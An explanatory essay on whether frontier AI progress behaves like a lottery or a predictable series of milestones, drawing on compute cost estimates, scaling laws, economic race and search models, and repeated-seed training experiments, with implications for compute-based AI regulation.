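# Chance and Predictability in Frontier AI Progress, and What They Mean for Compute Governance

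## The two views and the terms they need

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A small number of companies train them. In training, computers adjust a huge collection of initially random numbers until the model predicts text and performs tasks well. This computation, called "compute", is expensive. Anthropic, which makes Claude, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Our latest work*, a running list of findings from Epoch AI, which researches AI trends. Developers use some of their compute to answer customers' requests and the rest to try to make better models. People in the field describe what developers gain from the second use in two quite different ways.

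A company with $270 million left to spend on compute this year could put it all into one very large training run (one continuous attempt to train a model from a fixed recipe and dataset), using its best existing recipe. Or it could pay for a thousand experiments, each a thousandth of that size, to search for a better recipe. Real companies do some of both. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*, a March 2024 interview, Douglas, who then worked on Google's Gemini models, said that every team has to decide how much compute goes to research and how much to "scaling the last best thing that you landed on". The trade-off gets harder when compute is scarce. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that companies can keep enlarging their runs for a while by giving them a bigger share of total compute. Compute for experiments may then become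 harder to get.

On the milestone view, progress comes in stages whose cost a company can estimate in advance. The large run is then the safe purchase, because the company knows roughly how good the model will be before paying for it. On the lottery view, progress comes from costly draws with very unequal results. A draw is one attempt, either a run or a research idea, whose result nobody can know before spending the money. Most draws return little and a few return a great deal. The thousand experiments are then a thousand relatively cheap draws, and the large run may be a single very expensive one.

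### How companies make a frontier model

Researchers begin with small experiments, training one small model with a change to the recipe and another without it. An ablation is an experiment that changes or removes one part of a recipe to measure what that part contributes. Researchers also look for good hyperparameters, the settings they choose before training starts, such as the learning rate (how far each adjustment moves the model's numbers) and the batch size (how much data the model processes between adjustments). If a change helps small models, researchers test it at larger sizes.

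Pretraining follows. The model reads an enormous body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and tries to predict each next token. Its average prediction error is the loss. In the usual measure, a model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, and lower is better. A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss, or another score, as a function of compute, model size or data. A common form is

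L = E + A / C^α

where L is the loss, C is the compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and A and α come from fitting the curve to smaller runs. If α were 0.05, ten times the compute would cut the part of the loss above the floor by about 11%.

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming exercises, and training strengthens whatever led to successful attempts. Dario Amodei wrote in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that every company was still spending little on this stage, and that going from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that companies seemed to be using more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, though he was relying on posts on Twitter. After further testing,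 the company releases the model. The final training run is the run that produced the released model. R&D compute is everything the developer spends on computation for making models, including experiments, data generation and unreleased models.

Every run also has a random seed, a number that fixes its random choices, mainly the model's starting values and the order of the data. Two runs with the same recipe but different seeds produce different models.

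Computation is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations. AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024) explains one such operation as a computer multiplying or adding two numbers. FLOP measures the total number of operations, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second and would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed.

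For pretraining there is a simple estimate. The numbers that training adjusts are the model's parameters. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and in about four more when the computer works out how to adjust it. So

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. That is some 630,000 A100s at full speed for a week. (Many current models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and for those the formula takes that fraction. It also leaves out reinforcement learning.)

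Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP to dollars by dividing by the number of operations a rented chip actually completes in an hour and multiplying by the hourly price. They use an Nvidia H800, which has a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and assume that pretraining achieves 15% to 35% of that peak at a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 25% and $2, the run above takes about 135 million chip-hours and costs $270 million, the company's whole budget. Across both ranges, the cost varies from about $145 million to $675 million. Each of the thousand experiments would use 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP and cost about $270,000, or rather more in practice, because experiments tend to leave chips idle for longer.

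### The case for each view

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, stated the milestone view in *Three Observations* (February 2025): developers can apparently spend any amount and get "continuous and predictable gains". As a rule of thumb, he says a model's intelligence grows with the logarithm of the resources behind it, so each tenfold increase in spending raises it by about the same amount. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, illustrates this with invented numbers. A $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Investors like this predictability. Sutskever told the Dwarkesh Podcast that pretraining gave companies "a very low-risk way of investing your resources", whereas money is much harder to invest in research, because a company can only send its researchers off to come up with something.

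Even apparent surprises may fit a trend. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong, cheap model in January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. Amodei replied that if the cost of a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year, and DeepSeek's underlying model was about a factor of two behind the American models of a year before, then a training cost eight times lower than theirs was to be expected. The fourfold rate is his guess, and he was writing as a competitor and an advocate of tighter chip export controls. So his argument shows only that a steady trend could have produced DeepSeek's result.

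The lottery view can start from the same essay. Companies keep finding what Amodei calls compute multipliers, improvements measured by the factor by which they reduce the compute needed for the same result. Most are small, around 1.2×, some are around 2×, and once in a while one is around 10×. If their effects multiply, about thirteen of the small ones equal one of the largest. This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, very large values account for much of the total. For the company with $270 million, three small finds would make next year's run as good as a $470 million run with the old recipe, while one 10× find would make it as good as a $2.7 billion run.

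Researchers also can't easily tell which improvements are real. Douglas said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that changes that help at small scale can hurt at large scale, and that nobody knows for sure that a trend will hold. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that every smooth curve in a published report follows many early runs that went flat, and Douglas agreed. Final runs take only a minority of R&D compute at the three companies that Denain and Wu examined, and Amodei mentions large models that needed more than one try. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that a company with runs many times larger than its rivals' loses many times more when a gamble fails, so it may keep to proven methods. If so, there is a selection effect, and the largest runs look predictable partly because companies attempt only predictable ones at that size.

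But heavy spending on experiments is, by itself, weak evidence for either view. A company will run many experiments whether it expects most of its ideas to fail or wants to remove every doubt before it commits $270 million.

Much depends on how much compute it takes to try an idea. Sutskever pointed out on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the experiments in the 2017 paper behind the transformer, the design of nearly all current language models, used at most 64 chips, equivalent to perhaps two of today's. Patel answered that the transformer became the standard only after it had worked at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever accepted this. So an idea found with little compute can still need a great deal more before a company knows whether it is the right one to bet on.

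### Three places where chance can enter

People who argue about whether AI progress is a lottery are often talking about different things, because chance can affect a single training run, a research idea or the whole industry.

A single run can go well or badly for reasons unrelated to the quality of its recipe, such as an unlucky seed, a hardware fault, a software bug, or instability in the middle of training. The direct way to test for this is to repeat the run with a new seed and everything else unchanged, but hardly anyone can afford to do this at full size.

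With a research idea, it is uncertain whether the change works at all and whether it still works at full size. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* discusses a study that compared a modern transformer with the LSTM, an older design. At 10^23 FLOP, the newer recipe was more than 20,000 times as efficient, mostly because of two changes: the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and amount of data. That looks very much like a lottery. But the study's experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. The transformer's advantage also grew with compute, from 6.3× at 10^15 FLOP to 26× at 3 × 10^16. Much of the gain therefore came from scaling up an idea that everyone already had, which is closer to the milestone view.

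Progress across the industry can be steady even if each company's progress depends on luck, because the industry pools the results of many companies. If thirty teams each independently have a 10% chance of finding a certain improvement this year, there is a 96% chance that at least one will find it. The others soon have it too, since ideas spread through publications, rumours and imitation. Douglas and Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, both accepted a picture of this sort on the Dwarkesh Podcast, in which ever more researchers find marginal improvements that add up. Pooling works less well if two discoveries in a decade account for most of the progress, because luck does not average out over so few events.

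So one can consistently hold that repeating a training run gives nearly the same model every time, that the success of a research idea depends largely on chance, and that the industry's trend is steady.

### Predictable is not the same as smooth

A capability can jump suddenly and still be foreseeable. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and success at one step does not affect the next. If its success rate on each step rises from 50% to 90% to 99% over three generations, its success rate on the whole task rises from 0.1% to 35% to 90%. Someone who measured only whole tasks would see a sudden leap, but they could have predicted it by measuring single steps. Bricken made this point on the Dwarkesh Podcast about abilities that seem to emerge from nowhere in larger models, and Douglas added that researchers can often find a measure that changes more smoothly.

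Conversely, a gradual rise can surprise everyone if nobody knows how steep it is. Estimates of how fast better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability range from about 1.1× to 300× a year, according to the Epoch AI post that discusses the LSTM comparison. Its author's best guess is 10×, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. Over three years, a steady 2× a year compounds to a factor of 8 and a steady 50× to a factor of 125,000, though both curves are smooth. The milestone view requires progress to be predictable but not necessarily smooth, so a sudden leap counts against it only if the people who paid for the run could not have predicted it.

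### What each view leads one to expect

| Evidence | If the lottery view is right | If the milestone view is right |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs of one recipe | Results differ widely from seed to seed | Results lie close together, and the differences are small beside the gain from more compute |
| Extrapolation from small runs | Forecasts often miss at full size, and changes that helped small models stop helping | Forecasts from before the large run come out close, and the better recipe stays better |
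| Failed large runs | Common, and hard to explain even afterwards | Rare, or due to faults that engineers can find and fix |
| Company spending | Equal budgets bring very unequal results | Larger budgets reliably bring better models |
| Industry-wide trends | Long flat stretches and unforeseen leaps | Trends that forecasters can extend with success |

The rows of the table carry different weight. Steady industry trends are weak evidence against a lottery among ideas, because pooling many results can hide the luck in each one. Close agreement between repeated runs is not evidence about ideas either way. Extrapolation bears most directly on the company's choice, because it concerns what the company can know before it pays.

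Regulators in the United States and the European Union have tied legal duties to the amount of compute used in training. Heim and Koessler defend this measure as a first filter because a developer can estimate it before training starts and outsiders can check it. If more compute reliably produces better results, the amount used is a fair guide to what a model will be able to do. If compute instead gives developers more chances to succeed, a rule based on that amount can cover a failed model that used a lot of compute and miss a successful one that used little. A limit on compute would then also affect how many attempts companies can make.

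## What models of research and races predict

Economists have modelled research as a gamble for about half a century, mostly with patents in mind. Two families of these models are relevant to choosing between the lottery view and the milestone view. Race models describe who reaches a discovery first and how much a head start helps. Search models describe how good the best idea will be after a given number of attempts. Both involve chance, but can still produce progress that looks steady from outside.

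### Races with and without memory

In the simplest model of a race, the first firm to make a single discovery wins. A firm's spending sets its success rate h, the chance per unit of time that it makes the discovery. Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) and a 1980 paper by Tom Lee and Louis Wilde model races this way. If the firms' success rates add up to H, the chance that at least one has succeeded by time t is 1 − e^(−Ht), and a firm with rate h wins with probability h/H.

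Such a race is memoryless, meaning that past research does not improve a firm's chances. A firm that has searched for five years without success is exactly as likely to succeed tomorrow as a firm that started this morning and spends the same amount. This is the lottery view in its purest form. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues objected in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that this is hardly a race, because no firm can pull ahead.

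In a multi-stage race, a firm has to complete several stages in order. Each stage may still take a random amount of time, but the firm doesn't have to repeat a stage it has finished, so its past spending has bought it a position in the race. This brings the race closer to the milestone view, to a degree that depends on the number of stages.

Suppose a leader finishes stages at twice the laggard's rate. Whenever one of the two completes a stage, there is a 1/3 chance that it was the laggard. If a single success decides the race, the laggard therefore wins a third of the time. If the race has ten stages, the laggard has to complete ten before the leader does. That is the same as getting at least ten of the first nineteen completions, if both firms are imagined to carry on past the finish:

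P(laggard wins) = Σ C(19, k) × (1/3)^k × (2/3)^(19−k), for k from 10 to 19, ≈ 6.5%

where C(19, k) is the number of ways to choose k completions out of 19. With three stages the laggard's chance is 21%, and with five it is 14%. A head start has a similar effect. If two firms are equally fast but one has already finished three of the ten stages, the other wins only 23% of the time. In a memoryless race between them it would win half the time, whatever had happened before.

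More stages also make the finishing date easier to predict. Ten stages that average a month each take ten months on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.2 months. A single discovery with an average wait of ten months has a standard deviation of ten months. So the milestone view can hold even if each stage involves a lot of luck, provided there are many stages of roughly equal difficulty. But if one of the ten stages took 50 months on average, the total would average 59 months with a standard deviation of 50, making the project almost as unpredictable as a single discovery.

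These odds assume that both firms keep spending at the same rate, but real firms react to each other. Fudenberg and his co-authors showed that a tiny head start can drive a rival out, even when discovery is random. Their argument applies when both firms would lose money if they both raced to the end, and when the follower can't overtake the leader in accumulated experience. The leader will be the first to reach the level of experience at which staying in is profitable. The follower can foresee that it will then have to quit, so it quits now. If the research has two stages, however, the follower may stay in the race because it could make the preliminary discovery first and take the lead.

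*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) and *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) model races with several stages. In these models, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder when the gap closes. Because the leader works harder, leads tend to grow, so a laggard's chances would be worse than the calculation above suggests.

Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, thought that this got the behaviour of laggards wrong, at least in some industries. When Transmeta unveiled a power-saving chip in 2000, for example, Intel promised to match it within about a year and announced further technologies to put itself ahead. In his model, a firm's success rate depends on its current effort and its stock of knowledge from past effort. A firm with a large stock can ease off, and eventually the follower works harder than the leader.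 The models thus disagree about whether laggards give up or fight back because they make different assumptions about how past research helps.

All these models also include a prize for reaching a finish line. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that few technologies work that way. Nobody "won" electricity or the car, and a country two years behind in AI has somewhat worse AI rather than none. The post makes an exception for a system that improves itself so fast that once one developer reaches some threshold, competitors can no longer catch up a day later. Without such a threshold, the size of the gap between competitors matters more than who is ahead, which is closer to the situation search models describe.

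### Searching for the best draw

In a search model, a researcher spends resources testing ideas and then uses the best one found. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) works out the order in which to test ideas that differ in how promising they are and in the resources needed to test them.

His example is a firm that wants a cheaper way to make a product and can use only one of two technologies. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods and has a 20% chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing. With interest at 10% per period, developing alpha alone is worth 55.5 and developing omega alone is worth 19.7. Yet the firm should start with omega, because trying alpha only if omega fails is worth 56.3, against 55.9 for starting with alpha and trying omega only if alpha turns out badly.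 The low end of omega's distribution hardly matters, since the firm would lose 20 and two periods but could still develop alpha, while a success may end the search early.

Weitzman's general rule assigns each idea an index called its reservation price. For an idea that costs c to test and yields R with probability p and nothing otherwise, the index is R − c/p, if delay is ignored. The researcher tests ideas in order from the highest index to the lowest and stops once the best result so far exceeds the index of every untested idea.

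Suppose the company whose experiments cost $270,000 each has two candidates for the same part of its recipe: a long shot with a 1% chance of saving $100 million, and a safe tweak with a 90% chance of saving $20 million. The long shot has a much lower expected net gain ($0.73 million, against $17.7 million for the tweak) but a higher index ($73 million, against $19.7 million), so the company should test it first. A researcher who searches well will therefore fail often, especially early on, so a high failure rate in real experiments may reflect a good choice of what to test.

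### Thin tails and heavy tails

Suppose, for simplicity, that n draws are independent and come from the same distribution. How good the best draw will be depends on the distribution's upper tail, which determines how quickly exceptional values become rare.

A standard thin-tailed case is the exponential distribution with mean 1, in which the chance that a draw exceeds x is e^(−x). Picture the draws as the lifetimes of n light bulbs that last a year on average. With all n burning, the first failure comes after 1/n of a year on average. The exponential distribution has no memory, so the surviving bulbs are as good as new, and the next failure comes after a further 1/(n − 1) of a year. The last bulb, once alone, burns for another year on average. Its total lifetime is the best draw:

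expected best = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58

This gives about 2.9 for ten draws, 5.2 for a hundred and 7.5 for a thousand. Each tenfold increase in draws adds about 2.3.

A standard heavy-tailed case is the Pareto distribution with exponent 2. Its smallest value is 1, and the chance that a draw exceeds x is 1/x². Among n draws, an average of n/x² exceed x. The best draw tends to lie near the point where that number falls to one, which is x = √n. The exact average is slightly under twice as high:

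expected best ≈ √(πn)

That comes to about 5.7, 17.7 and 56. Each tenfold increase in draws now multiplies the best result by about 3.2.

The spread around these averages matters even more for the two views. This Pareto distribution has an infinite standard deviation, so the table gives the range containing the middle 80% of outcomes.

| Number of draws | Thin tail: average best | Thin tail: middle 80% | Heavy tail: average best | Heavy tail: middle 80% |
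|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.6 to 4.6 | 5.7 | 2.2 to 9.8 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 3.8 to 6.9 | 17.7 | 6.6 to 30.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 6.1 to 9.2 | 56 | 20.9 to 97.4 |

With the thin tail, the top of the range is 2.9 times the bottom after ten draws, 1.8 times after a hundred and 1.5 times after a thousand. With the heavy tail, the ratio starts at 4.4 and settles at about 4.7 as the number of draws grows. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) proves the general result. For an exponential tail, the best of K draws divided by log K approaches a constant. For a Pareto tail with exponent β, the best draw grows in proportion to K^(1/β), multiplied by a random factor that does not shrink as K grows.

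Two companies that each make a thousand thin-tailed draws will therefore make roughly the same progress, although neither could have predicted which of its experiments would succeed. If the draws are heavy-tailed, one company may well make several times as much progress as the other through luck alone.

A company's failure rate doesn't show whether it faces an exponential or a Pareto tail. As Jones points out, the chance that the next draw beats the best so far is about 1 in K after K draws, whatever the distribution. Going from 100 draws to 1,000 produces about 2.3 new records on average with either tail, so nearly all of the 900 extra draws achieve nothing. The tails differ in the size of the records. A new record beats the old one by 1 on average in the exponential case. In the Pareto case it is twice the old one on average, although half of new records improve on the old one by less than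 41%. Progress can therefore look steady even when nearly every attempt fails, as long as there are many attempts and each success is small compared with what has already accumulated.

How predictable progress looks also depends on the scale used to measure it. If the logarithm of a quantity has an exponential tail, the quantity itself has a Pareto tail. Suppose compute multipliers followed the Pareto distribution in the table. Measured in compute saved, the best find would be erratic, and more draws would not make it less so. On a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in draws would raise the average best find by half an order of magnitude, while the gap between the lucky and the unlucky company would stay at about two thirds of an order of magnitude. After enough draws, that gap would be small relative to the total. Altman's rule of thumb puts a model's intelligence on such a logarithmic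 scale, so the same progress could look steady to someone who follows test scores and erratic to someone who follows costs.

AI companies can often combine their improvements instead of keeping only the best one, an important possibility that best-of-n models leave out. If a company adds up many modest gains, luck averages out faster than in the table, unless one gain is much larger than the rest. *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994) derives a perfectly smooth economy from random research in a related way. It assumes a continuum of products, each with its own best technique, so the luck in individual products cancels out in the total.

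### What models of AI races assume

Researchers who model competition over AI differ widely in how much luck they allow. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries choosing between normal and accelerated development. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In the version that plays out over time, AGI arrives with the same probability in every round, which makes the race memoryless. The report lists this assumption as a limitation, because the probability may actually rise as knowledge accumulates.

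Luck also enters their model through x, the chance that a country developing at normal speed beats one that accelerates. Let A be the value of coming first, B the value of coming second, and c the harm that both countries suffer if either one accelerates. In the single-round version, a country gains by accelerating against a rival that holds back when

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

If the condition holds, both countries accelerate even though both would prefer mutual restraint. If it fails, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable. The earlier race example shows how much the outcome depends on x. Suppose that accelerating doubles a country's speed, that coming first is worth 100 more than coming second, and that the harm is 30. When a single success decides the race, x is 1/3, the gain from accelerating is about 17, and restraint is stable. When the race has ten stages, x is 6.5%,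 the gain is about 43, and neither country will hold back. In this model, then, a race is harder to stop when progress comes by milestones than when it works like a lottery, because extra speed leads to victory more reliably.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), combines the two kinds of race. In each period, a state that does research has a fixed chance of making one discovery, and discoveries accumulate. Nobody knows how many discoveries it will take to reach a breakthrough that the paper calls transformative AI. Each new discovery at the frontier has the same fixed chance of reaching it. A state that is behind can't reach it by repeating the leader's discoveries, so it has to catch up first.

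One illustration uses a 40% chance of a discovery per period and a 10% chance that a frontier discovery is the decisive one. If both states keep researching, a laggard that is one step behind has a 35% chance of winning. That chance falls to 17% at three steps behind and 8% at five.

Stafford and Trager use the model to study a deal in which the leader shares some technology and the laggard stops racing. In the same illustration, the deal works only when the gap is exactly two steps. A laggard one step behind would rather keep racing, and a leader three or more steps ahead has too little to fear from a race. The range of gaps at which the deal works depends on the amount of luck in the model, that is, on how quickly a lead turns into near-certain victory.

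Chance plays a smaller role in several models from 2026. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a firm's capability is the sum of its past development speeds, and only the timing of a disaster is random. In their earlier *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each firm advances at a constant speed until it stops. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives the leading country a constant pace. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a company advances by 1 step per round if it develops safely and by 1.5 steps if it doesn't, so a company that always develops unsafely is certain to be ahead of one that never does. Chance affects only how many rounds there are and whether a setback wipes out a company's winnings.

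*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) represents all the luck in a race with one number, σ, for technological uncertainty. If both sides behave alike, a frontrunner with a lead of Δ wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is 73% when the lead equals σ and 95% when it is three times σ.

These simplifications are reasonable for studying incentives, but they assume an answer to whether AI progress works like a lottery, so the models' results can't count as evidence for that answer. A treaty that holds in a model without luck might fail if a competitor that is behind could hope for a lucky breakthrough. If extra speed gave less of an advantage, a treaty that fails in the model might hold.

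### What the theory cannot settle

Whether research has a thin or a heavy tail is an empirical question, and economists disagree about the answer even for the economy as a whole. Kortum started from the observation that US productivity had grown at a roughly constant rate and patenting had stayed roughly flat, while the number of researchers had risen sharply, by a factor of six in four decades according to the published version, *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997). If researchers draw from a fixed distribution, records get rarer as the best technique improves, so it takes ever more researchers to keep up a constant flow of them. For that flow to produce constant percentage growth, each record has to improve on the last by the same percentage on average, which requires a Pareto tail.

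Jones reached the opposite conclusion, that thin tails can sustain exponential growth. In his model, ideas are recipes that combine ingredients, and N ingredients allow 2^N recipes. Most are worthless, but the number of recipes grows fast enough to make up for the thin tail. Each record then improves only slightly on the last, so the number of records has to rise over time. Yearly US patent grants did rise, reaching 390,000 in 2019, and the yearly number of "breakthrough" patents grew more than twentyfold over the twentieth century. Jones takes this as support for thin tails, but admits that changes in patent law make the counts hard to compare.

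AI companies have far shorter records. With the Pareto distribution above, one draw in a hundred exceeds 10. A researcher who tests twenty ideas has an 82% chance of seeing none that large, and might reasonably conclude that the tail is thin.

The calculations also assume that draws are independent. If a thousand experiments are minor variants of ten ideas, the company has made closer to ten draws than a thousand. Its expected best result is then closer to 2.9 than 7.5 with the thin tail, and closer to 5.7 than 56 with the heavy one. Correlation can also help, because a failed experiment may show which related ideas to skip. Weitzman listed this kind of learning among the things his model left out. *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) later showed that a rule based on reservation prices is still optimal for a large class of ways of learning. But the theory takes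 as given how much one AI experiment teaches about the next. It also takes as given how much different developers' experiments overlap, and having several developers search at once helps less if they all try the same things.

The cost of a draw is just as uncertain. A budget B buys n = B/c draws at a cost of c each. The company with $270 million gets a thousand draws if $270,000 is enough to learn whether an idea works, but only ten if that takes a $27 million run. The cost may also change over time, falling as computation gets cheaper or rising if new ideas need larger tests. The value of a bigger budget also depends on the tail. Doubling the number of draws from a thousand raises the expected best by about 9% with the thin tail and 41% with the heavy one, so a cap on the number of draws would reduce progress far more in the heavy-tailed case.

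## Repeating the same training run with different random seeds

A company that trains a model only once can't tell how much of the model's quality is due to luck. Researchers can measure this on small models by repeating a training run and changing only the random seed. In these experiments, loss and average test scores barely change from seed to seed, but a particular skill may appear in some models and not others.

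### Loss

Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, trained a model with 50 million parameters five times, using 6 billion tokens each time. At the best hyperparameters, the standard deviation of the loss across runs was 0.0027. The standard deviation was up to three times larger at higher learning rates or with smaller batches, probably because each adjustment to the model is then noisier.

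These differences are tiny beside the gain from more compute. The same team fitted a scaling law to its runs:

loss ≈ 1.03 + 60.9 / C^0.084

At the size of the repeated runs, ten times the compute would lower the loss by about 0.31, more than a hundred times the standard deviation of 0.0027. A seed one standard deviation better than average lowers the loss about as much as 2% more compute. If the standard deviation stayed the same in larger runs, it would correspond to a larger percentage of the compute, because the loss curve flattens. For the $270 million run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, it would correspond to about 8% of the compute, or some $22 million. But this estimate applies the formula far beyond the range of the runs it is based on, and the standard deviation may well shrink as runs get larger.

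A model with 1.5 billion parameters gave similar results in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026). Its three runs used different samples of a billion tokens each, so the variation between them probably overstates the effect of the seed alone. Even so, the standard deviation was between 0.0002 and 0.0032, depending on the settings.

Small differences between seeds can grow when researchers extrapolate from them. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes on the same 200 million tokens and fitted a curve to estimate the loss of an infinitely large model. Their estimate of 3.43 varied by up to 0.02 across three seeds.

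Nearly equal loss doesn't mean that two models have learned the same things. Kim and his co-authors also averaged the predictions of several 300-million-parameter models that differed only in their seeds. Three such models together had a lower loss than the 3.43 estimated for a single model of unlimited size. Averaging identical models would have gained nothing, so the seeds must have led to different mistakes. (These models read the same small dataset many times over, which may have made them differ more than usual.)

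### Fifty runs of the Pythia models

The most thorough published set of repeats extends Pythia, a family of open models that researchers use to study training. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 runs to the five that already existed, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes: 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Every run used the same settings and the same collection of about 300 billion tokens. The seed changed both the starting values and how the text was shuffled into batches.

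The runs developed in much the same way. Models of every size and seed started to give non-random answers after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. The researchers also measured how much grammatical and other linguistic information they could read out of the models' internal states. The amount rose and levelled off similarly across model sizes, with an average correlation of 0.99 between sizes.

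They then looked for outliers on the four benchmarks where every size did better than chance, counting any run more than two standard deviations from the average for its size. Only two of the fifty runs qualified, both with 410 million parameters, the largest size. Both had loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the loss during training. If size made no difference, the chance of both outliers being the largest size would be only 4%. This is some evidence that larger models are less stable, but two runs are too few to establish it.

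The researchers used statistics of each saved model's parameters to sort it into one of five states. The two outlier runs left the usual sequence of states long before their test scores fell, which suggests that a developer might be able to spot bad runs early and stop paying for them. But predicting a run's final score from its states required at least 120,000 steps, or 84% of the run, by which time most of the money would be spent. The prediction is also based on ten runs of one model size, two of them extreme, so it may not work elsewhere.

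Even the normal runs disagreed on individual questions. Their agreement was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, which means two models choose the same answer to a four-option question roughly five times out of eight. Their total scores were close because each model got different questions right.

### Skills that only some seeds learn

A few repeats are enough to estimate an average, but they can miss a distribution with two peaks. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) therefore trained small transformers with 200 seeds at each model size for addition and 250 for a counting task. The addition models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on adding 40-digit numbers.

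At many sizes, the scores fell into two clusters. Some models could add the longer numbers and others mostly couldn't, with few in between. The seed also affected how scores changed with size. On the counting task, one seed produced a sudden leap as the models grew, while another produced an almost straight line. The same seed gives unrelated starting values in models of different sizes, so each point on the curve is a new random draw. The curve leaps when one model lands in the low cluster and the next larger one lands in the high cluster.

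At a certain size, the most common score on the addition task shot up, but the share of runs that scored above 20% had been rising gradually, and so had the average score of those runs. Successes did first appear abruptly, when models reached three layers, and no smaller model succeeded. So the skill had a minimum size, but it was well below the size at which most runs learned it.

Training hundreds of large models would cost too much, so Zhao's team approximated it with Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values and continued training on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. They did this 80 times for each mixture. The results for the version with half a billion parameters depended on the share of MMLU questions:

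| Share of MMLU questions in the data | Results across 80 seeds |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most models score near 0%, because they fail to answer in the required format |
| 10% | Two clusters: one near 0%, the other at 25% (the score for guessing) or above |
| More than 20% | All models score around 25% or above |

With 1.5 billion parameters, every model reached about 25% or more on the 10% mixture. So either a larger model or more relevant data could make an uncertain result reliable.

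This is weaker evidence than 80 full training runs would be. All the models shared most of their starting values. The clusters differed mainly in whether a model had learned to answer in the right format, and a model at the bottom of the high cluster was still guessing.

A third experiment, on English grammar, helps explain how skills can vary so much when loss doesn't. The models learned to turn statements into questions. To turn "my unicorn that can fly does move" into a question, one has to move "does", the main clause's auxiliary verb, to the front. A model that moves the first auxiliary verb would wrongly pick "can". The training examples were all simple enough for both rules to work, so only testing on new sentences could show which rule a model had learned. Most models with six layers applied the correct rule every time, but some applied the wrong one every time. More data that pointed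 towards the correct rule made models more likely to learn it, but never certain to.

### Are sudden capabilities real?

These results bear on a long dispute about emergence, the apparently sudden arrival of new abilities as models grow. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues argued that some abilities appear only once a model reaches a particular scale. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these leaps are an artifact of all-or-nothing scoring, as in the ten-step task described earlier, where steady progress on each step looked like a leap on the whole task. Most of the leaps become smooth curves when the measure gives partial credit.

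Zhao and colleagues think both sides have missed something. To test the mirage explanation, they replaced all-or-nothing scores on addition with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer. The two clusters remained. They also remained on MMLU when the team measured loss instead of accuracy, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). The models' ordinary training loss, by contrast, had one smooth peak. For these skills, then, a forecaster with a better measure still could not have predicted which cluster the next run would land in.

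A skill may first appear in a model larger than the skill requires. Suppose that 10%, 40%, 70% and 95% of runs learn a skill at four increasing model sizes. If many researchers each train one model of each size, about 10% of them will first see the skill at the smallest size, 36% at the second, 38% at the third and 15% at the largest. They would probably each report a threshold but disagree about where it is. A researcher who trained ten models of the smallest size would have a 65% chance of seeing the skill at least once. Repeating small runs could therefore give early warning of a skill that larger models will learn reliably.

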